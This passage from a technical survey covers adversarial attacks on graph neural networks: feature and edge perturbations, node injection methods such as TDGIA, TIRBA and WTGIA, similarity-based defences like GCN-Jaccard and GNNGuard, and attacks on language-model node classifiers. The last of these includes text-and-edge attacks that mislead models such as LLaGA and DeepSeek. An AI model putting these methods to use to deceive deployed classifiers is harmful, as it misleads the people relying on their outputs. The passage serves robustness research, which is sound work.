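In the experiments, the attacker altered 1% of the nodes, changing 2% of the features at each. The table shows accuracy when the attacker could not alter the 10% of nodes with the most links. JK-Net combines the outputs of all its layers, and the version here had seven.

| Choice of nodes | GCN, Cora | GCN, Citeseer | GCN, PubMed | JK-Net, Cora | JK-Net, Citeseer | JK-Net, PubMed |
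|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.6 | 75.1 | 85.7 | 86.2 | 72.9 | 85.8 |
| Random | 81.3 | 71.3 | 82.0 | 68.8 | 60.8 | 75.9 |
| Most links | 78.2 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 60.7 | 52.5 | 63.4 |
| RWCS | 79.5 | 69.9 | 79.8 | 71.2 | 60.8 | 70.7 |
| GC-RWCS | 78.5 | 65.1 | 77.3 | 52.7 | 46.6 | 62.1 |

RWCS did less damage to JK-Net on Cora than choosing nodes at random, which shows how much the overlap matters. The greedy correction made the attack far stronger there, lowering accuracy by 33.5 points. The gains were much smaller against the two-layer GCN, and on Cora, choosing the permitted nodes with the most links worked about as well. The seven-layer JK-Net can spread a change over seven steps instead of two, which probably explains why 27 altered papers did so much more harm to it.

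The attack is not fully black-box, because Ma, Ding and Mei used the model's own gradients to construct ε. They averaged the gradients over all nodes, selected the 2% of features with the largest averages and used the signs to decide which way to push each one. They argue that an attacker could get such coarse information from knowing the subject, as a spammer might know which words look suspicious. That is plausible, but they tested it on two small artificial graphs with ten features per node, not in the benchmark experiments. In these tests, the attacker knew only a couple of the important features. On one graph, GC-RWCS reduced a GCN's accuracy from 83.6% to 74.0%, while attacking random nodes reduced it to 79.3%. On the other, GC-RWCS was no better than choosing the nodes with the most links.

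Describing the changes as affecting "1% of nodes" also understates their size. On Cora, 2% of the dictionary is 28 words, so altering that many in each of 27 papers changes about 750 entries of X, equal to 14% of the number of edges in this version of the graph. Later attacks, such as *GAIM* (2024), also treat node selection as influence maximisation, which means finding a few nodes whose combined influence reaches as much of the network as possible.

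### Why an edge usually does more than a word

The linear model Â²XW from Nettack makes it possible to compare the two kinds of change directly. The target's scores are

Σ_u [Â²]_{v₀,u} · x_u W,

where x_u is the row of features for node u. Changing x_u by δ adds [Â²]_{v₀,u} · δW to the scores. The weight [Â²]_{v₀,u} stays fixed, so the effects of several feature changes simply add up.

An edge change alters the weights and leaves every x_u unchanged. It brings in or dilutes all of a node's words at once, so its effect depends on how many informative words the nodes have.

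In the four-node example from the section on Nettack, each node had one word. Adding the edge t–c lowered the target's margin by 0.629 and adding a word to the target lowered it by 0.5, so the edge was worth about 1.3 words. If every node instead has ten words, each as informative as the original one, the target's margin starts at 10 and the same edge lowers it by 6.29. A single word still lowers it by 0.5, so matching the edge takes 13 word changes.

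Some real words are more informative than others, and an attacker would choose the most informative ones first, which makes the ratio smaller. Still, the example suggests why Zügner and colleagues found that changing edges raised their surrogate's loss more than changing the same number of features.

### Reproducing an edge change with features

With real-valued features, an attacker can imitate any edge change exactly in this linear model, at least for one target. Let s be the target's weighted sum of features, Σ_u [Â²]_{v₀,u} x_u, on the clean graph, and s′ the same sum after the edge change. Leaving the edges alone and changing only the target's own features by

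δ = (s′ − s) / [Â²]_{v₀,v₀}

gives the target the same sum s′, and therefore the same scores for every class. The required change is the shift in the sum divided by the target's weight in its own prediction.

In the original example that weight is 0.5. To imitate the edge t–c, the attacker must lower the target's value for word 1 from 1 to 0.458 and raise its value for word 2 from 0 to 0.717. The total change is 1.26, or 12.6 with ten words per node. Binary features can only be 0 or 1, so with them the attacker can only approximate the edge.

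Reproducing the edge change's effect on all nodes at once is harder. The attacker needs new features X′ with Â²X′ = Â′²X, where Â′ is the matrix after the edge change. If Â is invertible, the solution is X′ = Â⁻²Â′²X. The feature change can then be up to 1/λ² times as large as the change in the weighted sums, where λ is the eigenvalue of Â closest to zero, or up to 100 times as large for λ = 0.1.

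If Â has no inverse, a solution may not exist. In the four-node graph, t and a are linked only to each other, so the model gives them identical scores whatever their features are. Adding the edge t–c makes their scores differ, which no feature change on the original graph can do.

The training method in *Toward Enhanced Robustness in Unsupervised Graph Representation Learning* relies on this kind of similarity when it alters only features. The paper supports the similarity with a proof for a linear graph model and experiments on other models. However, the algebra above shows that a defender who trains only on small feature changes may leave out the equivalent of a single edge change.

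### One feature for one edge

Nettack's budget counts one changed word the same as one changed edge. Hsieh and Li (2021) use the same rule in *NetFense*, which lets a data owner alter a graph so that other people's models can't infer private labels, such as age or gender, but can still predict useful ones. They report that edge changes hide the private labels more effectively than feature changes do, which is another sign that the two aren't interchangeable.

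With real-valued features, the rule has no fixed meaning. Multiplying every feature by ten and dividing W by ten leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but the same attack on the features then uses ten times as much of the budget, while edge changes use the same amount as before. Some studies instead count changed entries, which avoids this problem but lets a single entry change by any amount. Comparisons between edges and real-valued features therefore need a limit on the size of each change as well as on the number of changes. Binary features avoid both problems because every change has size one, but changing a word and changing an edge can still differ greatly in effect.

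*Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2022) gives each edge its own cost, which is more realistic in principle. But it draws these costs at random between 1 and 5 in its experiments, and its attack doesn't change features.

They justify leaving out features by saying Nettack showed that an attacker must change about 100 node features on average to match the effect of changing only 5 edges. The text of the Nettack paper doesn't contain these numbers. Zügner and colleagues report only that changing edges had the stronger effect on the surrogate. A ratio of twenty features to one edge is possible, since the four-node example would produce it with 16 words per node, but it isn't an established result.

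### Feature attacks in the 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues ran feature versions of five attacks against four ordinary graph neural networks on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed. The attacks were Nettack; FGA, which follows the gradient of the loss; PGD, which adjusts all candidate changes together; PR-BCD, which does the same for random blocks of candidates; and SGA, which searches a small subgraph around the target. Nettack was the strongest overall, with an average rank of 1.52, followed by FGA with 2.56. The methods ranked in the same order as they did for edge attacks.

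The success rates were also very close. The table shows the percentage of Cora targets that a GCN misclassified after a single change and retraining.

| Attack | One edge change | One feature change |
|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| PR-BCD | 32.8 | 34.1 |
| PGD | 31.7 | 30.3 |
| FGA | 30.0 | 29.2 |
| SGA | 29.3 | 29.9 |

Taken at face value, these figures suggest that one feature change is about as effective as one edge change. That is hard to reconcile with the linear model or with Nettack's original results. The benchmark doesn't explain how each method alters a feature in the feature tests. If one "change" could move a value by more than one, or affect several words, the two columns wouldn't be comparable. The close agreement across five methods might also mean that the two sets of tests differed less than their names suggest. Until someone repeats these tests with the feature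 changes fully specified, they are weak evidence that changing a word is as effective as changing an edge.

Success rates differed much more between low-degree and high-degree targets than between any two methods. Feature attacks succeeded on average against 94.85% of low-degree targets but only 11.92% of high-degree ones. This fits the linear model, in which a well-connected node's prediction depends on the words of many neighbours, so one altered word is a small part of the total.

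Having many links thus protects a node when it is the target, but makes it more dangerous when the attacker controls it, because its altered features reach more predictions. Ma, Ding and Mei's limit on degree therefore matters a lot. When they barred the attacker from the top 30% of nodes by degree instead of the top 10%, the accuracy of JK-Net on Cora under GC-RWCS was 59.1% instead of 52.7%.

### Bounding the expected damage

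The tests above measure particular attacks. Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, instead ask how likely it is that a change of limited size will noticeably alter a model's output. They measure the size of a change as

α · ‖A − A′‖ + β · ‖X − X′‖,

after matching up the nodes of the two graphs. Here α and β set the exchange rate between edges and features openly. The main results avoid having to choose a rate, however, because they set one of the two to zero and treat each kind of change separately.

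A model's vulnerability is the probability that its output moves by more than a threshold σ when the input changes by less than ε. For feature changes to a GCN with L layers, Abbahaddou and colleagues prove that this probability is at most

γ = (ε / σ) · ŵ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_L‖.

The norms ‖W‖ measure how much each weight matrix can magnify a change. The factor ŵ is the largest total weight of the walks of length L − 1 that start at any one node, so it measures how widely the graph can spread a change. The bound is informative only when it is below 1.

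They conclude that feature attacks can do more harm in dense graphs, which have more walks. But the bound doesn't always grow with density. If every node has the same number of links and the walks are weighted as in their GCN, ŵ is exactly 1 however dense the graph is. Uneven degrees raise ŵ, as with the hub in the earlier example.

The corresponding bound for edge changes has an extra factor, ‖X‖, the size of the whole feature matrix. This agrees with the linear model, where an edge matters because of the features it carries. Both bounds are upper limits, so dividing one by the other wouldn't give the number of feature changes that have the same effect as one edge change.

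To lower the bound, Abbahaddou and colleagues propose GCORN, a GCN that keeps its weight matrices close to orthonormal during training. An orthonormal matrix preserves a vector's Euclidean length, so it can't magnify a small change measured by that length. The feature bound uses other norms, which can exceed 1 for an orthonormal matrix, so the theory motivates GCORN but doesn't fully guarantee that it lowers the bound.

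The experiments used normalised features and treated them as continuous. The table shows accuracy after three kinds of feature attack. The Nettack results cover only 40 selected targets that were originally classified correctly.

| Attack | Cora, GCN | Cora, GCORN | CiteSeer, GCN | CiteSeer, GCORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong random noise | 41.7 | 57.6 | 38.2 | 57.3 |
| PGD | 54.1 | 71.1 | 52.3 | 65.6 |
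| Nettack | 60.9 | 68.3 | 55.8 | 77.5 |

GCORN had the highest accuracy in 18 of 20 comparisons with a GCN and four other defences, across five datasets. On the largest graph, OGBN-Arxiv, it was only about one point more accurate than the GCN under strong noise and PGD. Random noise did more damage on Cora than PGD, an attack that uses the model's gradients, so the two probably involved changes of very different sizes. Nettack, changing only features, left the GCN correct on 60.9% of its Cora targets, whereas the original attack, which could also change edges, left it correct on about 1% of targets on Cora-ML. One would expect such a gap if edges matter more, but the feature scales and versions of the graph also differ.

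Abbahaddou and colleagues also estimate vulnerability by sampling random feature changes and counting how often the output moves too far. The method works for any model and doesn't depend on a particular attack. But a random change seldom points in the most harmful direction, so a low estimate doesn't rule out a successful attack. The proven bound is safer because it limits the effect of every change within the budget.

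*Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) presents the same analysis and method. Ngo and colleagues re-tested GCORN, but only against edge attacks. With one edge change per target on Cora, GCORN misclassified an average across seven attacks of 22.7% of targets after retraining, compared with about 29% for an ordinary GCN. Training GCORN took 55 seconds on Cora but more than an hour on PubMed, even though the computation needed to keep the weights orthonormal doesn't depend on graph size.

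## Adding new nodes, from invented feature vectors to written text

Someone who sells fake reviews can open new accounts but can't rewrite other people's profiles or delete their connections. Most of the attacks described so far require such edits to existing records. Similarly, authors in a citation network can't easily change a paper's text or citations after publication but, as Zou, Zheng and colleagues pointed out in *TDGIA* (2021), it is relatively easy to "publish" fake papers. Node injection attacks only add fake nodes, such as these accounts or papers.

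The attacked graph keeps the old matrices and extends them:

A′ = [ A, B ; Bᵀ, C ] and X′ = [ X ; X_new ].

B holds the edges between old and new nodes, C the edges among the new nodes, and X_new the new nodes' features. The budget usually limits the number of new nodes, the number of edges per new node, and the range of feature values.

Injection works only if the classifier uses edges that an attacker can create without the target's consent. A fake paper can cite any real one, and because Kipf and Welling's GCN ignores the direction of citations, the fake paper becomes a full neighbour of the real one. If a classifier used only the papers in each paper's own reference list, the fake papers would have no effect. On a social network, the attack needs a link that the other user doesn't have to accept, such as following.

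### One new node in the four-node graph

An attacker who edits an existing graph can do some harm by changing only an edge or only a word. An attacker who adds a new node has to choose both its edges and its words, and design them together. The words have no influence unless an edge connects the node to the graph, and if the node has no words, linking it to a target only dilutes the features that the target already receives.

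The four-node graph from the Nettack section shows this, in the version with ten words per node. The target t and its neighbour a have the same ten words, all counting towards class 1. The attacker adds a node w and links it to t. In the linear model Â²XW, the weights in the target's row become 0.444 for t, 0.340 for a and 0.340 for w, so the target scores 7.85 for class 1.

If w has ten class 2 words, like a real node, the target scores only 3.40 for class 2 and keeps its label. Linking t to the existing node c does slightly more harm because it also brings in some of the words of c's neighbour. But the attacker can give w as many words as the rules allow. With 24 class 2 words, the target scores 8.16 for class 2 and the model misclassifies it, which a single edge to a real node couldn't have achieved.

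### TDGIA: where to attach new nodes and what to put in them

Zou and colleagues designed their attack, TDGIA, for the rules of KDD Cup 2020, a data-mining competition. The contest used a citation network of 659,574 papers, including 50,000 test papers. Attackers could add up to 500 papers, each with up to 100 links, but only after the victim models had finished training. The attackers knew the graph and the training labels, but not the models or the test labels.

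TDGIA trains a GCN as its surrogate and uses the surrogate's predictions in place of the hidden labels, as Meta-Self does. It then adds the new nodes in five equal batches. For each batch, it chooses the edges before the new features are known, then optimises the features with the edges fixed.

To choose the edges, TDGIA gives every test node v a score,

μ_v = ( α p_v + 1 − α ) · λ_v, where λ_v = k₁ / √( deg(v) · d ) + k₂ / deg(v).

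Here deg(v) is the number of links v has, d is the number of links each new node may have, and p_v is the probability the surrogate gives to the label it originally predicted for v. The first term of λ_v is roughly the weight of a new neighbour in a GCN, and the second is its weight in a model that takes a plain average over neighbours. Including both should help the attack transfer to different kinds of victim model. The attack links the new nodes in the batch to the test nodes with the highest scores.

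Zou and colleagues set k₁ to 0.9, k₂ to 0.1 and α to 0.33. With d = 100, λ is 0.070 for a paper with 4 links and 0.010 for a paper with 100 links, a sevenfold difference. p_v can change the score by a factor of 1.5 at most, so TDGIA mainly selects papers with few links. Because it recomputes p_v before every batch, it also slightly favours papers that earlier batches have not pushed into another class.

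The features come next. An obvious approach is to minimise the average of ln p_v over the test nodes, but the slope of ln p_v is 1/p_v, which grows without limit as p_v approaches zero. The optimiser would then work hardest on papers that the surrogate already misclassifies. TDGIA minimises a different loss:

( 1 / |T| ) Σ_{v ∈ T} max( r + ln p_v, 0 )²,

where T is the set of test nodes and r is 4. A paper drops out of this loss once p_v falls below e⁻⁴, or about 1.8%. Ma, Ding and Mei's feature attack ran into the same problem, since its loss kept rising after accuracy had stopped falling.

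The new features must also stay within a fixed range, here −1 to 1, so that a defender can't spot them by their size. To set each feature, TDGIA takes the sine of a variable that can have any value and scales the result to this range. If the attack cut off larger values instead, a feature that passed the limit would have a gradient of zero, and the attack could no longer adjust it.

Zou and colleagues tested TDGIA against the twelve best defences from the contest, and against seven graph neural networks on two other large graphs. The table gives a weighted average of the attacked models' accuracy, with the most weight on the models that best withstand an attack. The FGSM attack gives new nodes random edges and gradient-based features. AFGSM uses a linearised surrogate model.

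| Attack | KDD Cup | Reddit | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.57 | 95.62 | 71.34 |
| Strongest contest entry | 64.87 | – | – |
| FGSM | 65.04 | 93.80 | 68.62 |
| AFGSM | 64.74 | 93.61 | 66.96 |
| TDGIA | 60.49 | 88.14 | 58.53 |

On the contest graph, TDGIA lowered the average by 8.08 points, more than twice as much as the strongest entry. The comparison isn't quite fair to the contestants, who couldn't see the defences. Zou and colleagues knew that most of the defences filtered out nodes with close to 100 links, so they limited each new node to 88 links. They imposed the same limit on FGSM and AFGSM, which makes those two a fairer comparison, and TDGIA still did about twice as much damage as either.

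Most of the gain came from choosing the edges well, which nearly doubled the damage compared with spreading them evenly or at random. The new loss helped less, increasing FGSM's damage from 3.53 to 4.14 points and AFGSM's from 3.83 to 4.09. The damage also depended on the surrogate, falling from 8.08 to 4.87 points when Zou and colleagues replaced the GCN with GraphSAGE, which can combine neighbours in other ways.

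These victim models were much more robust than the plain GCN used in most earlier studies. Most of the top contest attacks could reduce a plain GCN's accuracy from 68.37% to below 35%, but could hardly lower the accuracy of the twelve defences by more than 4 percentage points.

Zou and colleagues also prove that injection can change some prediction of any model that uses edges, as long as the order in which the nodes are listed doesn't affect the model's predictions. Suppose the model gives a node different labels in two graphs that have the same features but different edges. To each graph, the attacker can add copies of all the other graph's nodes except this one, with the same edges they have there. The two resulting graphs are identical except for node order, so the model must give the node the same label in both, and at least one of its original labels must have changed. The injected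 nodes nearly double the size of each graph, so the proof doesn't establish what an attacker can achieve with a small budget.

### Why injection can do more damage than editing

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* that the best injection attack does at least as much damage as the best editing attack with the same budget. They prove this for a linear model with fixed weights, like Nettack's surrogate.

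The main step of the proof imitates each edit with a new node. Suppose the editing attacker links the target u to another node v. The injecting attacker adds a node w and links it to both. Counting its self-link, w has three links. In a model with one round of mixing, it has the same effect on u as the edited edge if its features are

x_w = √3 / √( d_v + 1 ) · x_v,

where d_v is the number of links v had before, including the self-link. If v had ten neighbours, d_v is 11 and x_w needs to be only half of x_v. The attacker can then change w's features further to do more harm, which isn't possible with the features of a real node.

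However, the theorem counts adding a node, with two edges and a full set of features, as one change, the same as editing a single edge. Part of the advantage therefore comes from this way of counting the budget.

Chen and colleagues found that this freedom also makes the new nodes conspicuous. They measure the homophily of a node u by comparing its features with those of its neighbours:

h_u = cos( r_u, x_u ), where r_u = Σ_{j ∈ N(u)} x_j / √( d_j d_u ).

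N(u) is the set of u's neighbours, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for papers with no words in common. The definition uses features instead of classes because the attacker doesn't know all the labels. In the four-node example, t's homophily is 1 on the clean graph and drops to 0.54 after the attacker adds w, with its 24 class 2 words. The homophily of w is 0.

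Under simplifying assumptions, Chen and colleagues prove that optimising an injected node's features for damage never makes the node more similar to its target, and normally makes it less similar. A defence that drops edges between dissimilar nodes can therefore remove the injected edges while keeping some of the edges that an editing attack adds, since those join two real nodes. On Cora, the best defence of this kind was 85.7% accurate on the clean graph and 83.4% accurate under TDGIA. Against such a defence, injection did less damage than editing.

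### A homophily term in the attacker's loss

To get past these defences, Chen and colleagues add a term to the loss that the attacker minimises:

L_attack − λ · ( average of h_w over the new nodes w ).

Chen and colleagues use a "harmonious adversarial objective" with two terms. One rewards damage, and the other, weighted by λ, rewards new nodes that resemble their neighbours. A larger λ makes the new nodes harder to filter out but less harmful when no filter is used.

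The term also changes how an attacker should choose edges. TDGIA chooses them on the assumption that the features will later do as much harm as possible, which is no longer true. Chen and colleagues therefore propose methods that optimise edges and features in turn, including AGIA, which finds edges by gradient descent on edge weights, and ATDGIA, which adapts TDGIA's scoring rule.

The table shows accuracy on Cora without and with the homophily term. The first two results columns give the accuracy of the best defence in each group. The combined defences include techniques such as adversarial training and layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network. In these results, PGD links its new nodes at random.

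| Attack | Best homophily-based defence | Best combined defence | Average of all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 87.3 | 84.7 |
| PGD | 83.1 → 52.6 | 85.7 → 78.0 | 61.1 → 56.6 |
| TDGIA | 83.4 → 57.0 | 85.7 → 79.5 | 66.9 → 65.2 |
| AGIA | 83.4 → 47.2 | 85.8 → 75.3 | 60.1 → 53.8 |
| ATDGIA | 83.1 → 42.2 | 85.4 → 76.9 | 61.1 → 58.1 |

With the term, every attack reduced the accuracy of the best homophily-based defence to below the 61.8% achieved by a classifier that ignores the graph. So these defences had looked strong mainly because earlier attacks weren't designed to evade them. But the best combined defence lost at most 12 points compared with the clean graph. Averaged over all the models, the term lowered accuracy by only 1.6 to 6.3 points.

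All of these attacks happen after training, in the inductive setting, where the defender has no clean copy of the test nodes. Chen and colleagues prefer this setting to poisoning because a defender with a clean training graph can compare new data with it, whereas a model trained on poisoned data may show no sign of the poisoning. In their test, a GCN reached almost 100% training accuracy on Cora even when all the labels were random.

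They also object to judging an attack by node degrees, as Nettack does, because shuffling the features among the nodes would make the graph meaningless without changing any degree. Homophily compares a node's features with those of its neighbours, but it catches only new nodes with unusual features. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) tested injection with real users from other graphs, whose features the attack did not optimise. The attack hardly changed homophily, and no attacked test graph had lower homophily than the lowest value in the training graphs, so a simple homophily filter would have missed it.

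### One new node, one edge and access to the victim's scores

*Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (Lan and Yuan, July 2026) presents TIRBA, an attack that adds a single node after training to change the victim model's prediction for one target node. Unlike TDGIA, TIRBA queries the victim and uses its prediction scores as feedback. The attacker has no access to the victim's parameters or gradients.

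Like RL-S2V, TIRBA uses reinforcement learning. The reward after each step is the increase in the victim model's loss on the target node. This loss uses the model's original prediction as the label, so the attacker doesn't need the true one. One network generates the new node's features and edges, and a second estimates how promising the current state is, partly from the difference between the target and its original neighbours.

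Searching all combinations of a thousand or more words would take far too many queries. TIRBA therefore finds the victim model's second most likely class for the target, averages the features of accessible nodes assigned to that class, and steers the new node's features towards this average. Removing this guidance weakened the attack more than removing any other component.

Lan and Yuan allowed one new node with one edge per target. The table shows the percentage of targets that a GCN misclassified. The clean row shows this percentage without any attack, so an attack's damage is the increase over that row.

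| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 31.6 | 21.5 | 23.7 |
| Random | 23.7 | 37.0 | 22.8 | 62.8 |
| TDGIA | 28.6 | 41.2 | 25.8 | 70.0 |
| PGD | 48.0 | 58.6 | 52.4 | 69.2 |
| G²A2C, an earlier query-based attack | 33.1 | 53.7 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| TIRBA | 63.8 | 74.0 | 58.9 | 88.8 |

TIRBA was the strongest attack on every graph, against both the GCN and the three other victim models that Lan and Yuan tested. On Cora, one extra node with one link raised the GCN's misclassification rate by 44 percentage points.

 

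These results measure how well TIRBA designs features, but not how well it chooses edges. TIRBA always links the new node to the target first and chooses more edges only if the budget allows, and here the budget was one edge. The features can also take fractional values, even on Cora, where a real paper either contains a word or doesn't. On PubMed, adding a random node raised the error from 23.7% to 62.8%, so much of the damage there didn't require careful design.

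Lan and Yuan also tested only models without defences. TIRBA moves the new node towards another class and has no homophily term, so a defence that filters out dissimilar neighbours might remove many of the nodes it adds.

### From a feature vector to a readable text

Someone who uploads a fake paper submits text, which the defender's software turns into features. The attacks above write the features directly. In *Intruding with Words*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied attackers who have to supply the text. They attacked a trained GCN on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, and tested three ways of writing text for the new nodes.

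Their first method, ITGIA, optimises a feature vector and then uses Vec2Text to look for a text with that vector. The features come from GTR, a language model that turns each text into a vector of length 1, so ITGIA keeps its vectors at that length too. But only a small fraction of the vectors of length 1 correspond to sensible texts. The vectors of the recovered texts had an average cosine similarity to the optimised vectors of 0.14 on Cora and 0.06 on PubMed. Adding Chen and colleagues' homophily term raised these values to 0.67 and 0.59, because it draws the new vectors towards those of real papers, but the texts were still incoherent.

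VTGIA instead prompts GPT-3.5 to write a misleading paper, such as one on an unrelated subject or one that mixes all the topics in the dataset, and optimises only the edges. The text is readable, but the attack does little harm.

The third method, WTGIA, is a compromise that uses simpler features, which record whether each of 500 words is present in a text. It uses gradients to choose a limited number of harmful words for each new node, then prompts a language model to write a text that contains them. With an open model such as Llama 3, it can also block unwanted words. If the text leaves out some of the chosen words, WTGIA prompts the model to correct it.

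The table shows a GCN's accuracy on Cora with GTR features under the strongest version of each attack. WTGIA selected its words for the simpler features, not for GTR.

| Attack | Text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.2 |
| Optimised vectors | None | 31.1 |
| ITGIA | Incoherent | 71.4 |
| ITGIA with homophily term | Incoherent | 65.8 |
| VTGIA | Readable | 80.8 |
| WTGIA | Mostly readable | about 78 |

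The attack thus lost most of its effect when the attacker had to write real text. WTGIA was much stronger when the defender used the same 500 words as the attacker, lowering accuracy from 86.5% to about 48%. Its weak result in the table shows how much it depends on guessing the defender's features correctly, and a defender can change those features secretly.

Lei and colleagues also describe the conflict between damage, similarity and readability in a formula. Suppose the target has k words, the new node may have m, and the defender deletes edges whose cosine similarity is not above c. The new node can then have at most

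⌊ m − c √(mk) ⌋

words from other classes. In the four-node example, k is 10, and 24 class 2 words were enough to fool an undefended model. With c = 0.1, the new node must also have two of the target's own words. These add to the class 1 score, so the attacker now needs 26 class 2 words, or 28 words in all.

Four more words are easy to add to a feature vector, but a writer has to fit them into a text of limited length. As Lei and colleagues required more words, the language model left out more of them, and the attack on Cora and CiteSeer was strongest when the required words made up about 10% of the word list. They did not use a word co-occurrence test like Nettack's, because so many words occur together in these datasets that the test had little effect.

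*GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025) also designs edges and text together, but without a surrogate model. Of the eleven earlier attacks in its comparison, only WTGIA covers both.

### Classifiers that use language models

A language model can help classify nodes in two ways. It can turn each node's text into features for a graph neural network, or it can predict the node's class directly from the text and a description of the node's neighbours.

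The partial protection that Ma and colleagues found against Metattack generally held for poisoned text too, across eight language-model encoders and three graph neural networks. The language models may have seen the test papers and their topics during training, but their advantage over simple word features wasn't systematically linked to such leaks.

An attack that changes text and edges together can overcome much of this protection. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) introduces one called BadGraph. The table shows the accuracy of three graph neural networks on Cora, with features from the language model SBERT.

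| Model | Clean | Text only | Edges only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-GCN | 87.3 | 80.3 | 79.1 | 56.7 |
| GIN | 85.7 | 77.7 | 76.0 | 47.0 |
| GraphSAGE | 86.0 | 64.3 | 70.2 | 39.9 |

For all three models, the joint attack caused a larger loss than the two separate attacks combined. GIN lost 8.0 and 9.7 points under the separate attacks and 38.7 under the joint one. This is much clearer evidence for combining the two attacks than the 2019 Metattack appendix. However, it would settle how to divide a fixed budget only if the joint attack made no more changes in total than either separate attack.

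Language models that predict the class directly have different weaknesses. Lei and colleagues gave a language model the text of each Cora paper and some of its neighbours, without any labelled examples. WTGIA's fake papers lowered its accuracy only from 78.6% to 74.8%. A defender can always leave out the neighbours, which gives 67.9% accuracy that injected nodes can't affect. On PubMed, the model's clean accuracy was 89.8% with or without the neighbours.

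In *ZeroGAR*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared thirteen models that classify nodes in graphs they were never trained on. The attacks either changed edges near each target or used a language model to rewrite the texts of 10%, 20% or 40% of the test nodes. The table shows the average loss as a percentage of clean accuracy.

| Type of model | Edges changed | Text changed |
|---|---|---|
| Graph neural network with text features | 18.4 | 8.3 |
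| Language model that reads a description of the graph | 3.1 | 21.2 |
| Language model that receives the graph as encoded tokens | 2.5 | 20.3 |

Models were thus most vulnerable to attacks on the kind of data they relied on most. Graph neural networks were also more vulnerable to injected nodes. A stronger language model was less affected by misleading neighbours but could be more sensitive to misleading text.

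The contrast may be weaker than it looks, for three reasons. Zhang and colleagues chose the edge changes using a GCN as the surrogate, which makes the attack more effective against similar models. Some of the language models also had little accuracy to lose. LLaGA, for example, classified 14.8% of Cora papers correctly, about the same as random guessing among seven topics. Finally, the text attack rewrote papers to move them away from their predicted class. Unlike changes to citation edges, rewriting can change what a paper is about, and then a model that changes its prediction is correct.

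Smaller text changes can also work. In *TrustGLM* (2025), a word-level attack called TextHoaxer succeeded on 46.8% of its Cora targets against LLaGA, but only on 24.2% against GraphTranslator, which relies more on the graph. Some language models are also vulnerable to edge changes. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025), Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues found that attacks were more effective against LLaGA because it lists a node's neighbours in a fixed sequence. GraphPrompter, which first passes the graph through a graph neural network, was more robust, but small feature changes could mislead both models.

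WTGIA was designed to fool a GCN, so its weak effect on language models doesn't show that these models would resist attacks designed for them. BadGraph reduced the accuracy of DeepSeek, a general-purpose language model that received the Cora papers and their links in a prompt, by 76.3%.

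## Defences that use features to judge edges, and attacks designed against them

An attacker who wants to change a paper's predicted topic usually links it to papers on other topics, and those papers tend to use different words. A defender can therefore compare the features at the two ends of each edge and distrust edges between dissimilar nodes.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, found that such edges were the main tool of every attack they examined, including Nettack. For papers with binary word features, they measure similarity with the Jaccard index, the number of words that both papers contain divided by the number that at least one contains:

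J_uv = M₁₁ / ( M₀₁ + M₁₀ + M₁₁ ).

M₁₁ counts the words the two papers share, and M₀₁ and M₁₀ count the words that only one of them has. In one example, Nettack was allowed to change both the edges and the words of a Cora-ML paper with three links. It changed only edges, removing a link to a paper with an index of 0.113 and adding links to two papers that shared no words with the target.

In this example, Wu and colleagues describe the two papers with an index of 0.113 as similar, so genuine neighbours may share only a small part of their vocabulary. A defender who required much more overlap would delete many real citations.

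### Deleting suspicious edges before training

Wu and colleagues proposed a defence, known as GCN-Jaccard or Jaccard-GCN, that computes the Jaccard index of each edge's two nodes' features, deletes edges that score at or below a threshold, and trains an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph. They report that it protects against targeted attacks without lowering the GCN's accuracy.

The filter works only if genuine neighbours share features. On a graph with strong heterophily, where linked nodes tend to differ, it could delete the real edges and keep the false ones. It would also fail on PolBlogs with the identity matrix as features, because every pair of blogs would have an index of zero and the filter would delete every edge. Numerical features need a different measure of similarity.

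The filter also can't restore a genuine edge that the attacker has deleted, and it uses the features without checking whether an attacker has changed them.

### GNNGuard: weighting neighbours by similarity

Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, proposed a defence that repeats the comparison inside the network. At each layer, GNNGuard computes the cosine similarity s_uv between the current vectors of two linked nodes. In the first layer these are the original features, and later they are the vectors that the network has computed so far. The similarities then determine how much each neighbour contributes:

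α_uv = ( s_uv / Σ_w s_uw ) · n_u / ( n_u + 1 ), and α_uu = 1 / ( n_u + 1 ).

The sum covers the neighbours of u, and n_u is the number of neighbours with nonzero similarity to u. Suppose a node has three neighbours with similarities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.05. A plain average would give the node and each neighbour a weight of 0.25. GNNGuard keeps the node's own weight at 0.25 but gives the two similar neighbours 0.353 each and the dissimilar one 0.044.

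GNNGuard also removes an edge if a small learned function of its two weights, α_uv and α_vu, gives a result below a threshold. The two weights can differ because each node has its own neighbours. To prevent sudden changes between layers, GNNGuard mixes each layer's weights with those of the previous layer, in a proportion that it learns during training.

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) reports that the published code works differently. The code turns off the learned removal and instead drops every edge with a similarity below 0.1. It also applies the exponential function to the normalised similarities of the remaining neighbours. These lie between 0 and 1, so the results lie between 1 and 2.72, and no remaining neighbour can count more than 2.72 times as much as another before smoothing and the usual scaling by degree. In practice,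 the code relies more on the cut-off, and less on gradual weighting, than the formula suggests.

Zhang and Zitnik report that GNNGuard improves on earlier defences by 15.3%, although their abstract gives this figure as an average and their introduction as a maximum. They also call it the first method to successfully defend graphs with heterophily. For those graphs, it compares the nodes' structural roles instead of their features, so it still relies on linked nodes being alike in some way.

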